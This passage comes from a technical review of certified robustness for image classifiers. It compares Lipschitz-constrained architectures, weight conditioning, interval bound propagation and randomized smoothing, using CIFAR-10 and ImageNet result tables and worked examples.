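| AOL (2022) | capped | 136 | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 | 0.40 |
| SLL (2023) | capped | 236 | 73.3 | 64.8 | 55.7 | 47.1 | 0.38 |
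| LiResNet | penalty on the Lipschitz bound | 83 | 81.0 | 69.8 | 56.3 | 42.9 | 0.35 |
| BRONet (2025) | all 1 | 68 | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 | 0.35 |
| LipNeXt (2026), smaller | all 1 | 64 | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 | 0.38 |
| LipNeXt (2026), larger | all 1 | 256 | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 | 0.36 |

Between the Cayley network of 2021 and the larger LipNeXt of 2026, certified accuracy rose by 11 to 12 points at each radius, and the median radius grew by a little under half. About half of the rise at 72/255 comes from classifying more images correctly. The Cayley network certifies 62 percent of its correctly classified images at that radius. If LipNeXt certified the same share, its higher ordinary accuracy would raise its certified accuracy to 52.9 percent. The remaining 5.9 points come from larger radii on the images it classifies correctly.

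AOL has the largest median radius in the table, although it is one of the older methods. At radius 108/255, its certified accuracy is 5.7 points higher than that of the larger LipNeXt, but its clean accuracy is 13.4 points lower. A loss that keeps rewarding extra margin on easy images would produce this pattern, so the difference may come more from the training objective than from the layers. Because the ranking depends on the radius, a paper can make either network look better by choosing which radius to report.

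### How much of the gain comes from conditioning?

Cayley layers are orthogonal by construction, so the 2021 network already had the best possible condition number in each of them. Yet Lai and colleagues certified 66.9 percent of the test images at a radius of 72/255 with a larger network that also used Cayley layers, 20.5 points more than the 2021 network. They had also added generated images to the training set and used newer training methods.

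The next table lists this comparison with others in which less changed at once. All figures are certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 at 72/255.

| Change | Before | After | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley layers: larger network, generated images, newer training | 46.4 | 66.9 | +20.5 |
| BRONet: generated images | 57.2 | 67.4 | +10.2 |
| LipNeXt with 256 million parameters: generated images | 58.8 | 68.0 | +9.2 |
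| LipNeXt: from 64 to 256 million parameters, no generated images | 59.2 | 58.8 | −0.4 |
| LipNeXt: from 256 to 512 million parameters, generated images | 68.0 | 68.6 | +0.6 |
| LipNeXt: shifts that mix neighbouring pixels | 43.7 | 58.8 | +15.1 |
| LipNeXt: absolute value on three quarters of the channels instead of MaxMin | 58.0 | 58.8 | +0.8 |
| LipNeXt: resetting all singular values to 1 after each pass through the data | 57.2 | 58.8 | +1.6 |

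The generated images come from a diffusion model and give the network many more examples than the 50,000 in the CIFAR-10 training set. They help more at larger radii. With them, BRONet's ordinary accuracy rises by 5.6 points, and its certified accuracy rises by 7.7 points at a radius of 36/255 and 12.0 points at 108/255.

Hu and colleagues attribute the need for extra data to robust overfitting, in which a network's margins keep growing on the training images but shrink on new ones. The results for the two LipNeXt sizes fit this explanation. Without generated images, the larger network's ordinary accuracy is 3.5 points higher than the smaller one's, but its certified accuracy at 108/255 is 2.6 points lower. With generated images, doubling the size from 256 to 512 million parameters improves every figure, and ordinary accuracy reaches 92.7 percent.

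The experiment with the shifts shows that orthogonal weights are not enough without a suitable architecture. Without the shift, the orthogonal matrices R and Rᵀ on either side of it cancel, and a LipNeXt block passes no information between pixels. Every weight matrix is still orthogonal, but ordinary accuracy falls from 85.0 to 62.2 percent and certified accuracy falls by 15 points. Shifting all the channels instead of a quarter of them also lowers certified accuracy, to 51.4 percent at radius 72/255. Hu and colleagues suspect that the network then loses information about where in the image a feature was.

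The last row comes closest to testing conditioning alone. Leaving out the reset lowers the score by 1.6 points. But without the reset, the singular values probably drift only slightly from 1, so this is weak evidence about the effect of badly conditioned weights. None of the comparisons changes only the loss, so its share of the gains since 2021 is unknown.

### Seven ways of building the weights

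Lai and colleagues trained networks with seven weight constructions, all with generated images. Their comparison is the most direct evidence on whether it matters how a network controls its singular values. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results, as Hu and colleagues reprint them.

| Construction | Singular values | Parameters (millions) | Ordinary accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | at 72/255 | at 108/255 |
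|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOT | all 1 | 59 | 85.7 | 76.4 | 65.1 | 52.2 |
| Cholesky | all 1 | 68 | 85.4 | 76.6 | 65.7 | 53.3 |
| SLL | at most 1 | 83 | 85.6 | 76.8 | 66.0 | 53.3 |
| Cayley | all 1 | 68 | 86.7 | 77.7 | 66.9 | 54.3 |
| SOC | all 1, up to truncation | 83 | 86.6 | 78.2 | 67.0 | 54.1 |
| Penalty on the Lipschitz bound | free, but large ones raise the loss | 83 | 86.7 | 78.1 | 67.0 | 54.2 |
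| Block reflector | all 1 | 68 | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |

At 72/255 the best and worst constructions are 2.3 points apart, while generated images alone added about 10 points to BRONet. The top four are within half a point of each other, which is about the standard error for 10,000 test images. Their order also changes with the data set. On CIFAR-100, Cayley layers are best at 72/255 with 37.8 percent, and SOC is best at 108/255 with 27.8 percent. The reprinted table gives network sizes but not training settings, so size or tuning may explain some of the remaining differences.

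The penalty is useful for comparing capping with equalising because it does not directly raise small singular values. It still certifies 67.0 percent at 72/255, the same as SOC, and only the block reflector certifies more. The five constructions that make all singular values equal average 66.4 percent certified, and the other two average 66.5 percent.

This result doesn't show that unequal singular values are harmless. Small singular values reduce the slope that a network needs for large margins, so training may make the singular values more equal even when no constraint requires it, as it does in AOL, CPL and SLL layers. The accuracies in the table don't show whether this also happened in the network with the penalty.

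This is plausible because LiResNet, the residual network usually trained with this penalty, has linear blocks that compute x + Wx. If the spectral norm of W is 0.1, all singular values of the block lie between 0.9 and 1.1, so its condition number is at most about 1.22. Such a block starts close to the identity, so it needs no constraint to be well-conditioned.

In the early experiments of Anil and colleagues, equalising the singular values helped much more, but capping them rarely made them equal on its own. The two findings would be consistent if equalising helps mainly when training would otherwise leave the singular values unequal. For the recent large networks, the seven constructions give such similar results that computing time and memory are better reasons for choosing between them.

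### Capping more than the largest singular value

Certified accuracy depends on both the size of the radii and the number of correct answers. *How to build and train your recurrent-depth model* (Pethick, 2026) instead compares weight constraints by median certified radius among networks of similar accuracy. Recurrent-depth models apply the same block of layers many times, and the paper's theory relies on a bound on the block's Lipschitz constant, but the experiment trains a single block that runs only once.

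The block is a SwiGLU layer, which many language models use. It normalises the input to get a vector u of limited length and multiplies u by two matrices to get Wg u and Wv u. It then applies a smooth activation to Wg u, multiplies the result entry by entry with Wv u, and multiplies that product by an output matrix Wo.

The spectral norms alone don't give the best bound for this layer. Let a be the first result after the activation and b the second. If the input changes, the product changes by

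(change in a) × b + (new a) × (change in b),

entry by entry. The length of the first term is at most the length of the change in a times the largest entry of b. The change in a is at most 1.1 × ‖Wg‖ times the change in u, where 1.1 is the steepest slope of the activation. Each entry of b is one row of Wv times u, so it is at most the length of that row times the length of u. The second term works the same way with the matrices swapped. The whole bound is therefore proportional to

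‖Wo‖ × (1.1 × row(Wv) × ‖Wg‖ + row(Wg) × ‖Wv‖),

where row(W) is the length of the longest row of W. A network can lower this bound by shortening its longest rows as well as by lowering its spectral norms.

The room this leaves depends on the shape of the matrix. In the experiment, Wg and Wv each have 256 rows and 64 columns. If all 64 singular values equal s and the rows have equal lengths, each row has length s × √(64/256) = s/2. A cap of s on the spectral norm alone allows a row of length s, twice as long.

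Pethick generated random inputs and used a fixed "teacher" network of the same type to label each with one of ten classes. All 256 rows of the teacher's Wg and Wv were random and nonzero in one task, and only eight were nonzero in the other. Pethick then trained networks with four kinds of limit on the weights, trying a range of step sizes and limit values. The certified radius was the margin divided by the product of √2 and the bound computed from the finished weights, and misclassified inputs counted as having radius zero. The table shows the largest median radius, in thousandths, among runs that reached a given accuracy.

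| Limit on the weights, and optimiser | 256 rows, 70% accuracy | Same, three times as many steps | 8 rows, 85% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of squared entries, SGD | accuracy not reached | 2.76 | 3.01 |
| Size of each entry, Adam | 2.52 | 2.98 | 3.26 |
| Largest singular value, Muon | 3.97 | 4.10 | 5.34 |
| Largest singular value and longest row, modified Muon | 4.75 | 5.04 | 5.25 |

Capping the largest singular value gives a radius 1.6 times as large as limiting each entry, and also capping the rows increases it by another factor of 1.2. With longer training, the first factor falls to 1.4, although those runs used one random seed instead of three. On the task with eight nonzero rows, the row cap makes no real difference because the solution needs a few long rows.

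Under a tight limit on the spectral norm alone, the longest row of Wg reached 0.97 of the spectral norm, and the weights concentrated in a few rows and singular values. In a related test with a wider teacher and a somewhat looser limit, widening the trained network from 256 to 1,024 rows left its accuracy at about 56 percent. With both caps, the same widening raised accuracy from 68.0 to 72.9 percent. Here the spectral cap did not lead training to even singular values, unlike in the capped image classifiers that Hu and colleagues describe.

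The experiment has weaknesses as a test of the constraints. The optimiser changes together with the limit, and Muon differs from Adam and SGD in ways that could affect the result on their own, such as replacing each update with a matrix whose singular values are all equal. The radii are also tiny, since a median radius of 0.005 is less than a thousandth of the inputs' typical length of 8. The comparison uses only certified radii, so it can't show whether a larger radius comes from a tighter bound or a more distant decision boundary. All four limits are caps, so the experiment doesn't test whether making the singular values equal would do better.

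### Studies that target the condition number

Three research groups have tried to make networks more robust by lowering the condition numbers of the weight matrices. They mainly measure accuracy under attack, which can rise while the certified radii stay at zero.

Singh and colleagues measured only accuracy under attack. They tested their orthogonality penalty with a one-step attack and with an iterative attack, which takes several small steps and is usually stronger. On handwritten digits at a perturbation of 0.1, the ordinary network had 79 percent accuracy under the one-step attack and the penalised network had 88 percent. Under an iterative attack of the same size, these figures fell to 20 and 46 percent. The penalty still helped, but the one-step attack had missed most of the adversarial examples. At 0.15, both networks had less than 4 percent accuracy under the iterative attack.

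On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, the penalty's benefit also shrinks at larger perturbations. Under the one-step attack, the penalty raised accuracy from 21 to 27 percent at a perturbation of 0.1, but at 0.25 both networks had an accuracy of about 0.2 percent.

Savostianova and colleagues studied compressed networks. They replace each weight matrix with a product USVᵀ, where U and V are tall, narrow matrices with orthonormal columns and S is a small square matrix. This needs far fewer parameters, but they found that the condition number of S often grows very large during training. After each update, their method, CondLR, computes the singular values of S and moves any outside a narrow band to the nearest edge of the band, so the condition number never exceeds 1 + τ for a chosen τ.

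The table shows some of their CIFAR-10 results for VGG16, a standard convolutional network. The attack takes one step and changes each colour value by at most 0.006, about 1.5 brightness levels.

| Training method | Condition number of each weight matrix | Parameters removed | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | not limited | none | 90.9 | 46.4 |
| Cayley SGD | 1 | none | 89.7 | 45.1 |
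| Projected SGD | 1 | none | 85.8 | 41.2 |
| Low rank, no limit | not limited | 50% | 90.0 | 38.6 |
| CondLR, τ = 0 | 1 | 50% | 91.3 | 41.6 |
| CondLR, τ = 0.1 | at most 1.1 | 50% | 91.2 | 52.1 |
| CondLR, τ = 0.5 | at most 1.5 | 50% | 90.0 | 48.8 |

Limiting the condition number helps the compressed networks, and CondLR with τ = 0.1 beats the full-size network. But the three methods that force a condition number of 1 all do worse than ordinary training. On handwritten digits, at a perturbation of 0.06, Cayley SGD reaches 95.0 percent accuracy and Projected SGD reaches 62.6 percent, against 93.3 percent for ordinary training. Both methods train full-size networks with a condition number of 1, so something else must explain the 32-point gap between them. When CondLR removed 80 percent of the parameters of VGG16, accuracy under attack fell below that of the ordinary network for every τ. Savostianova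 and colleagues note that existing certificates could be restated with condition numbers, but they report no certified radii.

Schotthöfer, Yang and Schnake (2025), in *Dynamical Low-Rank Compression of Neural Networks with Robustness under Adversarial Attacks*, use a penalty instead of a fixed band, and their method also adjusts the rank during training. For a square matrix S with r rows, the penalty is

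R(S) = ‖SᵀS − α²I‖, with α² = ‖S‖²/r,

where the norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Since α² is the average of the squared singular values, R is zero exactly when all singular values are equal, whatever their common size. They prove that

κ(S) ≤ exp(R(S) / (√2 σmin²)).

If the singular values are 1.1 and 0.9, R is 0.28 and the bound on the condition number is 1.28, close to the true value of 1.22. If they are 2 and 0.5, the bound is about 1,800, although the true condition number is 4. The bound is therefore useful only when the singular values are nearly equal.

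In one layer of a VGG16 network trained on aerial photographs, compression raised the condition number from 2.0 to 3.4. Under a one-step l2 attack of strength 0.3, accuracy was 55.0 percent for the full network and 43.4 percent for the compressed one. With about 95 percent of the parameters removed, the penalty raised accuracy under an attack of strength 0.1 from 72.4 to 78.7 percent. Schotthöfer and colleagues also report their main result as accuracy under attack, which they recover or improve relative to uncompressed networks.

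For convolutional layers, all three groups reshape the kernel into a matrix and control that matrix's condition number, which can differ greatly from the condition number of the convolution. The kernel (0.6, 0.8) from the previous section has a condition number of 1 as a matrix, but its convolution over four values has a condition number of 7. This mismatch is a further problem because a radius from the product bound depends on the singular values of the convolution.

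These studies provide some evidence that badly conditioned weights make compressed networks easier to attack, but not that a lower condition number enlarges certified radii. Computing radii from the product bound would have taken little extra work, but most of the radii would probably be close to zero in networks trained without a limit on that product.

### ImageNet and the comparison with smoothing

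Certified accuracy is much lower on ImageNet, where Lipschitz papers usually report it at a radius of 36/255. Hu and colleagues also tested separately trained networks at a radius of 1, which is about seven times as large and common in work on randomized smoothing.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Generated images | Ordinary accuracy, trained for 36/255 | Certified at 36/255 | Ordinary accuracy, trained for 1 | Certified at 1 |
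|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 | no | 45.6 | 35.0 | 18.8 | 14.2 |
| BRONet | 86 | no | 49.3 | 37.6 | – | – |
| BRONet | 86 | yes | 52.3 | 40.7 | – | – |
| LipNeXt | 1,000 | no | 55.9 | 40.3 | 40.2 | 21.1 |
| LipNeXt | 2,000 | no | 57.0 | 41.2 | 41.0 | 22.4 |

At radius 1, the largest LipNeXt certifies 22.4 percent of the images, 8.2 points more than LiResNet. It also has about 39 times as many parameters and a different architecture, so the gain can't be attributed to orthogonal weights. Much of the gain comes from ordinary accuracy, which more than doubles. LiResNet certifies about three quarters of the images it classifies correctly, while LipNeXt certifies a little over half.

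At a radius of 36/255, BRONet trained with extra generated images has about 4 percent as many parameters as the largest LipNeXt, but its certified accuracy is only half a percentage point lower.

To study the effect of size separately, Hu and colleagues trained LipNeXt networks of different shapes on 400 of the ImageNet classes and measured certified accuracy at radius 1. At a depth of 32 blocks, doubling the width from 1,024 to 2,048 raised certified accuracy from 22.9 to 26.2 percent, and doubling it again to 4,096 raised it to 30.0 percent. Each doubling quadruples the number of parameters. Greater depth helped less. At a width of 2,048, certified accuracy was 26.2 percent with 32 blocks, 26.9 with 64 and 26.8 with 128. Among networks with one billion parameters, those with 32 blocks worked best.

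The deepest LipNeXt lost almost no certified accuracy compared with the one half as deep, which is still useful evidence for conditioning. In a linear network with 128 layers of condition number 1.1, the product bound could make the certified radius up to about 200,000 times too small. With orthogonal layers, the bound stays at 1 at any depth.

Randomised smoothing certifies considerably more ImageNet images at radius 1 than the largest LipNeXt. In Lin and colleagues' comparison, a smoothed network trained with noise certifies 34.6 percent, 12 points more than LipNeXt, and an ensemble certifies 39.6 percent, 17 points more. Hu and colleagues point out that most smoothing studies test at most 1,000 images, which gives a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the gap is too large to be due to chance.

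At smaller radii, the ranking depends on the methods compared. On CIFAR-10, the same two kinds of smoothed classifier certify 51.8 and 60.1 percent at a radius of 0.25. At a radius of 72/255 (about 0.28), the larger LipNeXt certifies 58.8 percent, and the 512-million-parameter version trained with generated images certifies 68.6 percent. Smoothing with the strongest diffusion models certifies more than 80 percent at 0.25.

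A LipNeXt certificate takes one forward pass and does not depend on random samples, while the smoothed classifiers needed between 25 seconds and two minutes per ImageNet image. On these figures, smoothing is the better choice for someone who needs large radii on ImageNet and can wait that long.

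## Does conditioning also help interval bounds and smoothing?

Conditioning the weights tightens the product bound because that bound multiplies spectral norms. Interval bounds and smoothing do not use this product, so conditioning does not necessarily help them. Interval bounds can be extremely loose even when every layer is perfectly conditioned, and the smoothing formula does not contain the weights.

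### Ten rotations

Suppose each of ten layers rotates its input by 45 degrees:

(a, b) → ((a − b)/√2, (a + b)/√2).

The matrix is orthogonal, so its spectral norm and condition number are both 1. In the form Kaulen and colleagues use, IBP multiplies the half-widths of the box by the absolute values of the weights. These are all 1/√2, so a half-width of ε becomes ε/√2 + ε/√2 = √2 ε. After ten layers, the half-width is 32ε.

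The true set of outputs stays the same size. The first layer rotates the square of inputs by 45 degrees, and IBP replaces the result with the smallest axis-aligned square that contains it. No input maps to the corners of this larger square, but the next layer rotates them too, and IBP encloses the result in a still larger square. Ten rotations of 45 degrees add up to a quarter turn, which maps the original square onto itself, so the correct half-width is ε.

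We can compare the rotation with a matrix whose rows are (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6). Each network applies its matrix ten times, the score is the first output plus 1, and the input is (0, 0).

| | Rotation | Averaging matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Singular values of each layer | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0.2 |
| Condition number of each layer | 1 | 5 |
| Robust l-infinity radius | 1 | 1 |
| Radius from IBP | 0.03 | 1 |
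| Robust l2 radius | 1 | 1.41 |
| Radius from the product bound | 1 | 1 |

The product bound is exact for the rotation, and IBP is exact for the badly conditioned matrix. However, the averaging network has a serious weakness, because its outputs for (1, 0) and (0, 1) are nearly identical. Each layer shrinks the difference between the two coordinates to a fifth, so after ten layers the output is practically the mean of a and b.

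The rotation problem gets worse in larger layers. IBP multiplies the width of a uniform box, along each output coordinate, by the sum of the absolute weights in the corresponding row. In an orthogonal matrix with n columns, every row has length 1, so this sum lies between 1 and √n. It equals 1 only if the row has a single nonzero entry, as in a matrix that reorders its inputs. For a random orthogonal matrix with 512 columns, the sum is about 18. This factor is exact for one such layer. The product of two such layers is also a random orthogonal matrix, so the exact factor for both together is still about 18, but IBP gives about 326.

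### The weights that make interval bounds tight

Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, define the tightness of IBP as the exact half-width of the output divided by the half-width that IBP computes. For a network of linear layers they prove that

exact half-width = |W_K … W₁| × ε

IBP half-width = |W_K| × … × |W₁| × ε.

The exact formula multiplies the matrices before taking absolute values, so positive and negative terms can cancel, whereas IBP takes absolute values first. The tightness is 1/32 for the ten rotations, 2/3 for the two-neuron network from the section on interval bounds, and 1 for the averaging matrix.

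With two layers, IBP is exact for every box if and only if, for each pair of input and output, all paths through the hidden neurons have the same sign. The sign of a path is the sign of the product of its two weights. In the two-neuron network, the paths from b all have the same sign, but the paths from a do not.

Nonnegative weights always meet this condition. Other weights can too, but their signs are tightly constrained. Mao and colleagues show that if no weight is zero, then for the four entries in any two rows and two columns of the combined matrix, the signs of three determine the sign of the fourth, so only 19 of the 100 signs in a 10-by-10 matrix can be chosen freely.

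This rule forces the signs of any two rows to agree in every column or differ in every column. The products of their entries then all have the same sign, so they cannot sum to zero and the rows cannot be orthogonal. Two layers without zero weights therefore cannot compute an orthogonal map for which IBP is exact.

Capping the spectral norm doesn't help either. Dividing a layer's weights by a constant changes both half-widths by the same factor, so the tightness stays the same. With random initial weights, tightness falls as the inverse square root of the width, and exponentially with depth. For two linear layers with 500 hidden neurons between them, the tightness is 0.056.

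### What training does to tightness

Training on interval bounds makes them much tighter. Mao and colleagues proved this for linear networks under certain conditions and measured it in ReLU networks. The table shows their results for a four-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10. They measured tightness for very small boxes around each input, and took the accuracies of COLT and IBP-R from earlier publications. COLT does not use interval bounds, and IBP-R uses them only as a weak penalty.

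| Training method | Tightness at 2/255 | Ordinary accuracy | Certified | Tightness at 8/255 | Ordinary accuracy | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 0.001 | 81.2 | – | 0.007 | 69.3 | – |
| COLT | 0.009 | 78.4 | 60.7 | 0.057 | 51.7 | 26.7 |
| IBP-R | 0.033 | 78.2 | 62.0 | 0.124 | 51.4 | 27.9 |
| SABR | 0.182 | 75.6 | 57.7 | 0.950 | 48.2 | 31.2 |
| IBP | 0.803 | 63.0 | 51.3 | 0.977 | 42.2 | 31.0 |

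In the adversarially trained network for 2/255, the IBP box is about a thousand times too wide. Higher tightness goes with lower ordinary accuracy in every row. At 8/255 it also goes with higher certified accuracy, except for the last small step. Certified accuracy doesn't follow this pattern at 2/255, where IBP-R certifies 10.7 points more than IBP with a tightness of only 0.033. The verifier used branch and bound, so it could make up for loose intervals at the smaller radius.

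Interval training benefits more from width than from depth. When Mao and colleagues trained networks of 3 to 13 layers with IBP at 2/255, certified accuracy on the training images peaked at seven layers, although a deeper network should be able to fit more. Beyond that depth, tightness rose again, which they interpret as a stronger restriction on the weights. Doubling the width of a seven-layer network raised certified accuracy for IBP-R from 60.87 to 62.03 percent at 2/255. Widening helped in every setting in their table except IBP at 8/255, where certified accuracy fell from 34.17 to 33.98 percent, although they write that it helped in all settings.

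None of these experiments constrained the singular values, so they do not test conditioning directly. Given the sign condition, however, an orthogonality constraint is unlikely to help IBP training, because the constraint pushes the weights towards the cancellations that IBP cannot account for.

### Smoothing and the steadiness of the vote

For a fixed σ, conditioning the weights can enlarge the smoothing radius, σ × Φ⁻¹(pA), only by making the vote more lopsided.

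A Lipschitz constant does give some control over the vote. Suppose the network's scores have Lipschitz constant L, and let m be the median margin of the winning class over the noisy copies. Half of the copies have a margin of at least m, and every point within m/(√2 L) of such a copy still has a positive margin. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which identifies half-spaces as the worst case much as in the smoothing theorem, then gives

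σ × Φ⁻¹(pA) ≥ m / (√2 L).

The right-hand side is the Lipschitz radius with the median noisy margin in place of the margin at x. So conditioning raises this lower limit on the smoothing radius when it raises the margin relative to L, just as with the Lipschitz radius. The smoothing radius can be much larger than this limit. A network with a very large Lipschitz constant can still predict the same class for almost all noisy inputs, because the noise rarely lands where the network is steep.

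Delattre, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *The Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Tradeoff for Enhanced Randomized Smoothing*, point to a second, smaller effect. A score with Lipschitz constant L has a variance of at most σ²L² under the noise. A lower variance makes the average of the samples more accurate, so the program subtracts less from it for sampling error. With 10,000 samples and a failure probability of 0.001, their confidence bound subtracts 0.021 if the variance is 0.25, the maximum for a score between 0 and 1, and 0.006 if it is 0.01.

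This only works if the program averages scores instead of counting votes. A vote jumps from 0 to 1 when two scores cross, however slowly the scores change, so near a tie its variance is 0.25 for any L.

### A Lipschitz bound inside the smoothing proof

Delattre and colleagues also include L in the certificate. They replace each vote with a list of nonnegative scores that sum to a fixed total r. They compute this list with sparsemax, which picks the one closest to the network's raw scores and so does not increase the Lipschitz constant. The smoothed classifier averages these lists over the noise.

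Consider a single score that lies between 0 and r and whose slope is at most L. It changes fastest on average if it is 0 on one side, r on the other, and climbs between them on a ramp of slope L and length r/L. The slope of the averaged score at the middle of the ramp is L times the probability that the noise stays on the ramp:

smoothed Lipschitz constant ≤ L × P(|noise| < r/(2L)),

where the noise is a single normal number with standard deviation σ. This is never larger than L, nor than r/(σ√(2π)), the constant that smoothing gives without any knowledge of the network. For L = 1 and r = 1 the three values are:

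| σ | Network alone | Smoothing alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 3.99 | 1.00 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The combination helps most when the two separate constants are equal. It then lowers the constant by 21 percent, which makes the radius about 26 percent larger. For an ordinary network with L = 100 and σ = 0.5, the gain is less than 0.01 percent, so the method needs a network with a small Lipschitz constant.

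Delattre and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with a network built to have a Lipschitz constant of at most 5 and trained with noise. They set r to 3, chose σ to make the two separate constants equal, and took 10,000 samples per image. The figures are certified accuracies in percent.

| Certificate | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's Lipschitz constant | 40.0 | 24.6 | 13.7 |
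| Smoothing | 47.9 | 27.9 | 6.4 |
| Both | 52.6 | 35.1 | 21.9 |

The combined bound is clearly better than either of the others on this network, but the larger LipNeXt has certified accuracy over 20 points higher at each of these radii, without any sampling. The smoothing row is also weaker than it could be, because all three rows divide a margin by a Lipschitz constant. Cohen and colleagues' formula first passes the averaged scores through Φ⁻¹, which gives a larger radius.

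For two classes, with r = 1 and σ at its best value, an average score of 0.7 for the winning class gives a radius of 0.50σ from smoothing with a plain margin, 0.63σ from the combined bound and 0.52σ from Cohen and colleagues' formula. At 0.9 the radii are 1.00σ, 1.27σ and 1.28σ, and at 0.99 they are 1.23σ, 1.55σ and 2.33σ. Using the Lipschitz constant therefore improves on Cohen and colleagues' formula only for images on which the smoothed classifier is fairly unsure.

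The same paper reports gains for the diffusion-based system of Carlini and colleagues. At radius 1.0, certified accuracy rose from 29.9 to 32.4 percent on CIFAR-10 and from 51.6 to 53.9 percent on ImageNet. These gains come from choosing a better map from raw scores to averaged ones and from the variance-based confidence bound. The certificates use Φ⁻¹, not the new Lipschitz constant.

Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, start from the same contrast between a radius that grows linearly with the winning probability and one that grows without limit as that probability approaches 1. They derive a new smoothing radius that accounts for the base classifier's Lipschitz continuity, and argue that networks trained with noise develop small local Lipschitz constants on their own. If so, the benefit would extend to ordinary architectures.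 But the certificate then needs a proven local constant. An estimate from sampled gradients would not be enough, for the same reason that the CLEVER score is unsound.

### Penalising spectral norms in a smoothed majority vote

In *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier*, Jin, Yi and Huang (2025) study a classifier that adds normal noise with the same σ to both the weights and the input, then takes the majority vote. They prove a bound on its error on new data that also holds under perturbations up to a certified radius. The proof allows more noise, and hence a larger radius, when the product of the layers' spectral norms is smaller.

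Jin and colleagues penalise the correlation between rows of weights to lower the norms. For a matrix with two rows of length 1 whose cosine is 0.8, the squared singular values are 1.8 and 0.2. Making the rows perpendicular changes both to 1, which lowers the spectral norm from 1.34 to 1 and the condition number from 3 to 1. To save time, they penalise only the product of all the weight matrices, leaving out the ReLUs. They estimate the correlations from the outputs under input noise, once per pass through the data, which added between 0.5 and 3.3 percent to the training time.

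The shortcut can leave large spectral norms unpenalized, because a layer followed by its own inverse gives the identity matrix, which incurs the smallest possible penalty however large the two layers' norms are. The penalty lowered the product of the norms in experiments, but Jin and colleagues measured this only on small networks with three hidden layers of 32 neurons, trained on handwritten digits and on Fashion-MNIST. They also trained a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer one on ImageNet but did not report spectral norms for either.

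Certified accuracy improved on all four data sets. Jin and colleagues show the results only as curves, and describe the gain in radius as "modest". They chose σ separately for each network, as the largest noise level at which noise in the weights reduced training accuracy by no more than 2 percent on the digits, or 5 percent on the other data sets. A penalised network that tolerates more weight noise therefore gets a larger σ, and the radius is proportional to σ if the vote stays the same. This means the curves don't show whether the penalty also made the vote steadier.

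The radius formula of Jin and colleagues is also looser than necessary. Averaging over the weight noise gives each class a score between 0 and 1 at every input, and the standard smoothing theorem applies to such scores as well as to votes. At pA = 0.9, their formula gives a radius of 1.01σ, while the theorem's formula, σ × Φ⁻¹(pA), gives 1.28σ.

### Using the spectrum of the images

The singular values of the data can also be used to enlarge the smoothing radius. Photographs lie close to a space with far fewer dimensions than an image has colour values. Awasthi and colleagues find this space with principal component analysis, which picks out the directions in which the images vary most. They project each noisy image onto the space before classifying it. Like a denoiser, the projection counts as part of the base classifier.

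Noise in n coordinates has a length of about σ√n, and projecting it onto k dimensions reduces that length to about σ√k. The projection barely changes the image, so σ can grow by a factor of up to √(n/k) before the projected noise is longer than the original noise was. With 200 components for each colour channel of 1,024 values, that factor is 2.3. In experiments on CIFAR-10, about half of the theoretical increase worked best.

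At a radius of 1.0 and a certified accuracy of at least 35 percent, their network had an ordinary accuracy of about 65 percent, compared with about 50 percent for the method of Salman, Li and colleagues. At very small radii the older method was better, because the projection discards some detail. The singular values of a projection are all 1 or 0, and the zeros help here by removing noise that an orthogonal layer would pass on in full.

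A projection can also improve the conversion from l2 to l-infinity. The usual conversion divides the l2 radius by √n, the largest l2 length of a perturbation with l-infinity size 1. For a classifier that sees only a k-dimensional projection of the input, the divisor is the largest length such a perturbation can have after projection, which lies between √k and √n. For two coordinates, projecting onto the direction (1, 1) keeps the perturbation (1, 1) at its full length of √2, while projecting onto (1, 0) shortens it to 1. Awasthi and colleagues therefore look for projections built from sparse directions. Computing the divisor exactly is NP-hard, so they use a fast algorithm that returns a proven upper bound, which keeps the certificate sound. They apply this to images written as frequency coefficients instead of pixels, so the radii limit the change in each coefficient and are not comparable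 with the usual pixel radius of 8/255.

The same kind of projection harms interval bounds. Mao and colleagues analysed a network that compresses its input to k random directions and then expands it. If the input has many more than k coordinates, the exact box around the output is wider than the input box by a factor of about √(2k/π), and the IBP box is wider by about 2k/π. For k = 200, these factors are about 11 and 127.

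## What limits the gain?

The best networks trained without generated images certify about 59 percent of the CIFAR-10 test images at an l2 radius of 72/255, which is a barely visible change. This limit could come from the images, the functions that constrained networks can compute, the loss, or a shortage of training data.

### How much room the images leave

Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018), in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, measured the l2 distance from each image to the nearest image of another class. On CIFAR-10, this distance is at least 4.58 for 95 percent of the images.

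They also proved that a classifier can use all of this distance. If images with different labels are always more than c apart, the classifier's score can be a cone of height 1 over every positive image, falling to zero at distance c/2, and an upside-down cone under every negative one. This score has slope 2/c, so every image gets a certified radius of c/2. For 95 percent of the CIFAR-10 images, this radius would be at least 2.29, more than five times the largest radius that papers usually report.

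The score is zero outside the cones, so it does not classify most new images, and Huster and colleagues expect it to generalise poorly. But it shows that the distances between the known images do not force the radii to be small.

They therefore suspected that the networks were limiting the gain. They trained networks on handwritten digits with a penalty on the product of the layers' norms. Strengthening the penalty enlarged the certified radii at first, but beyond some point it only reduced accuracy. Adding layers helped little. The certificates were no better on the training images than on new ones, so the networks were underfitting.

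### Can constrained networks compute the right functions?

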